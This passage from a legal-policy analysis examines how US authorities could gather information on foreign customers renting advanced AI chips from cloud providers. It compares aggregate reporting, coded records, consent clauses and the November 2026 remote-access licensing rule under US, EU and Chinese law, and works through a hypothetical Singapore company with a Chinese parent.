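An agency could instead ask each provider for monthly totals by country, such as how many foreign customers rent more than 1,000 advanced chips and how many chip-hours they use. Officials would not learn who the customers were, but they could see, for example, if use by Singapore-registered companies had tripled, and they would know which provider to ask about it. Providers could probably send such figures under the SCA as it stands. Each total would have to cover enough customers, because if a country had only one large customer, officials could easily guess who it was. Statistical offices withhold totals that cover too few companies or that one company dominates.

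A coded record would be more useful. It might show that "customer 17" is registered in Singapore, has a Chinese parent company and rents 4,000 chips, but the agency would need legal process to get the name. Police often work this way with IP addresses. In a case that reached the Tenth Circuit (2025), the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children traced an IP address to a computer in Albuquerque, New Mexico. State investigators then used grand jury subpoenas to get the account holder's identity from the internet provider.

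The center could receive those reports because Congress had written an SCA exception for them. Coded records of cloud customers would probably need an exception too, since each record still concerns one customer. That exception would make detailed usage records easier to get than names, whereas the SCA usually lets investigators get a name with a subpoena but requires a court order for detailed usage records. Congress might accept this because billing records without names expose customers less.

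The agency would also need a subpoena power that covers lawful training runs. IEEPA might provide one for foreign customers if a declared emergency applied, but Congress would have to create one for other customers.

Coded records would largely avoid the GDPR if they described only companies. They would help less under French law, because a record of a French missile maker's use of AI chips may be sensitive even without the company's name, if officials could guess which company it was.

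### Consent in the service terms

A provider could include a contract clause under which it gives the Commerce Department the name and owners of any customer renting more than 1,000 advanced chips, along with the number of chips and hours rented. The Stored Communications Act (SCA) allows disclosure with the customer's "lawful consent" but does not define the phrase. The clause would be safest in a negotiated contract that the customer's lawyers had read, and weakest in terms that customers could see only by following a link on a sign-up page. It should also exclude workload content, since the SCA lets customers consent to disclosure of that too.

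The argument that customers consented is stronger if they can choose a provider that does not report. If a regulation made every US provider use the clause, a customer could argue that it had no choice. The government would answer that a company able to spend millions of dollars on computing can rent from a foreign provider or buy its own chips. That answer is fairly convincing for a large company but weak for a start-up that has already built its software around one provider's services.

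The customer's consent also does not waive the provider's own Fourth Amendment rights, which Airbnb relied on in New York. A provider could therefore object to the reports if a regulation required it to adopt the consent clause, though it could hardly object if it had adopted the clause by choice.

Consent is weak under the GDPR when it is a condition of service. Under Article 7, regulators must take "utmost account" of whether a contract depends on consent to data use that the contract does not require. Under the regulation's preamble, such consent is presumed not to be freely given. The provider can run 4,000 chips without telling an American agency who administers the account, so the clause requiring consent to that disclosure clearly falls under this rule.

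If the provider relies on consent to send the data out of the EU, that consent must also be explicit, and the provider must first explain the risks. The hypothetical Singapore company could not consent on behalf of its administrator in Frankfurt or its individual shareholders, and the provider could not penalize anyone who later withdrew consent.

A contract clause can still help in Europe if the reports name only companies, because the GDPR then generally doesn't require consent. The clause would also make a Data Act objection less likely, since a customer that has agreed to share its usage totals can hardly claim them as trade secrets.

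### Licensing and the November 2026 rule

In a licensing design, a company that wants to supply or use advanced chips applies to the agency and gives it the facts, so the agency receives files on applicants rather than on every customer. Commerce's November 2026 rule on remote access is the main current example.

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires a license if the shipper knows that an overseas data center will supply computing above the threshold to companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials decide applications case by case.

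The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. For example, 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second makes 4,800 units, as Chiao's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* shows. The arithmetic for an Nvidia H100 is:

1,979 trillion operations per second × 8 bits ≈ 15,832 units

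12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

Newer chips reach the threshold sooner. About 330 of Nvidia's B200 chips, at roughly 36,000 units each, would be enough.

The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data center starts supplying covered companies above the threshold, its owner or operator must get a license. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers American chips even inside foreign-made equipment. Data centers that were already supplying such companies before November 19, 2026 have until February 17, 2027 to get a license if they want to continue.

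Applying could be awkward for these operators because they may have to tell the bureau whom they have been supplying. The bureau said in 2009 and again in 2014 that cloud computing was outside its export rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But Morrison Foerster warns that the new rule contains "contestable" claims about the legality of earlier arrangements with Chinese companies.

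The bureau's summary mentions no general duty for data centers to report the results of their ownership checks to the bureau, so officials would see a customer's details mainly in a license application. An operator may also need to ask what the customer is doing with the chips, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems (software that suggests products or posts) and a customer's bill does not show whether it is running one.

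The only regular report in the summary comes from a separate part of the rule. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if monthly reports are filed, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), and Morrison Foerster explains that the shipper has to file them. A chipmaker that reports selling chips to a cloud company is not disclosing records of its own cloud customers, so the SCA does not bar the report. If the reports also had to name the people who rented the chips, the cloud company would have to supply that information, which would raise the SCA problem again.

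Garekar's *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (2026) describes the result in Singapore as a two-tier system, with strict licensing for local operators and an exemption for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so an American provider's data center in Malaysia still needs a license if it supplies Chinese companies above the threshold.

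Licensing avoids most of the SCA problem because customers may give the government their own information. If the provider applies and names its customer, it needs the customer's consent, but a customer that wants the chips has a good reason to consent. European law is also easier to satisfy with licensing. Under the EDPB's 2018 guidance, the exception for legal claims can cover a company seeking approval for a merger abroad. A single license application that names a few owners is similar, but a monthly report is not.

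The agency can also vet the data center operator and let the operator screen most of the customers. A January 2026 rule on chip exports (Federal Register, 2026) made certain licenses conditional on the chips' recipient having "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures." The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let data centers apply for approval in advance.

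These checks can be slow. i2Coalition cited a 2022 survey in which banks took between 31 and 210 days to review a customer and spent between $500 and $4,500. The Commerce Department had estimated 20 minutes and $39 for each identity check under its 2024 proposal. The bank figures are probably the better guide for a company with several layers of foreign owners. The cost is small compared with a rental worth millions of dollars, but a 210-day review would run well past the 90-day deadline.

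The main weakness of licensing is that officials hear only from companies that apply. An operator that does not check a customer's ownership carefully may never realize that it needs a license, although the rule treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge. A Chinese company can also split its rentals to stay below the threshold.

Governments in Southeast Asia have not tried to block the rule. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centers there should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Singapore's ministries said they were studying the rule and did not condone companies using the country to get around other countries' export controls. Both have a strong reason to cooperate, because countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter chip controls under the rule.

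The department cited ECRA to put the rule into force without first asking for comments, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The details may still change, since the public can comment until January 19, 2027.

### The Singapore company under three designs

Suppose the Singapore company rents 4,000 H100 chips, 2,000 in Virginia and 2,000 in Frankfurt, where the provider's German subsidiary runs the site. The Chinese parent owns 60 percent of the company. The outcome depends on which design the government uses.

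Under a threshold design, the Commerce Department might order reports on every foreign customer with more than 1,000 advanced chips. If one of them were a Singapore company with a Chinese parent, current law would bar the provider from reporting even the company's name without the company's consent. If Congress wrote an exception, the provider could report the company's name, address and parent without further legal process. The GDPR would not generally protect those details, but it would conflict with a report from Frankfurt that named the company's administrator or individual shareholders. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act would be a smaller obstacle because it largely exempts business contact details.

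The provider could also report 5.76 million chip-hours over 60 days. EU law might restrict reporting the Frankfurt half of that figure if regulators treated the bill as the customer's data under the Data Act, and the GDPR would restrict reporting the administrator's log-in times. The report would leave out the code, training data and model weights, which investigators would normally need a warrant to obtain. China could forbid the whole report under Decree 835 if its officials named the American rule as an improper foreign measure. A reporting threshold of 10^26 operations would avoid all these issues, because 4,000 H100s running at full 8-bit speed for 60 days would perform less than half that many.

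Under a provider-judgment design, the provider might learn from a trade magazine that the Chinese parent builds drones for the army. Under current law, the provider could close the account but could not volunteer the company's records to the government. The department could subpoena the name and payment details if it heard of the company another way, and prosecutors could seek a court order for the chip-hours if they were conducting a criminal investigation.

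Under an exception like the one in the Cloud Security Act, the provider could choose to send the company's name, ownership details and bill, because the parent owns more than half of the company. The administrator's name and log-ins would add nothing to the suspicion, so the provider could not easily justify sending them under either the exception or the GDPR. It could send content only if that was reasonably necessary, for example code that an engineer had seen during a repair and that mentioned the drones. If the code came from Frankfurt, the provider would also have to comply with the Data Act. China's Article 36 would not apply to records in Virginia or Frankfurt, and Decree 835 is less likely to cover a report that no foreign rule required.

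Under the November 2026 rule, the 2,000 chips in Frankfurt amount to about 31.7 million units, more than two and a half times the threshold. The company is headquartered in Singapore, but its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so the provider would need a license for a new rental. With the company's consent, the provider could give the bureau the company's name and ownership, the number of chips and the planned dates. The application would not need log-in records or the company's code. If the company was running a recommender system, the provider would need only enough information about the system's purpose to claim the exemption.

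The most likely foreign obstacle to the license is Chinese law. If the parent keeps its ownership papers on a server in China, it may need official approval before giving them to an American agency that enforces export controls. Without the papers, the provider might not be able to finish its checks. EU law would matter mainly if the application named individual owners or staff.

The provider might not need a license for a rental that had already begun. If the 60 days started on November 18, 2026, they would end on January 17, 2027, a month before the deadline for existing services. The rule does not cover the Virginia chips, so the company could move its Frankfurt work to Virginia and rent all 4,000 chips there without a license, unless the provider knew that the work would support certain foreign weapons or military intelligence.
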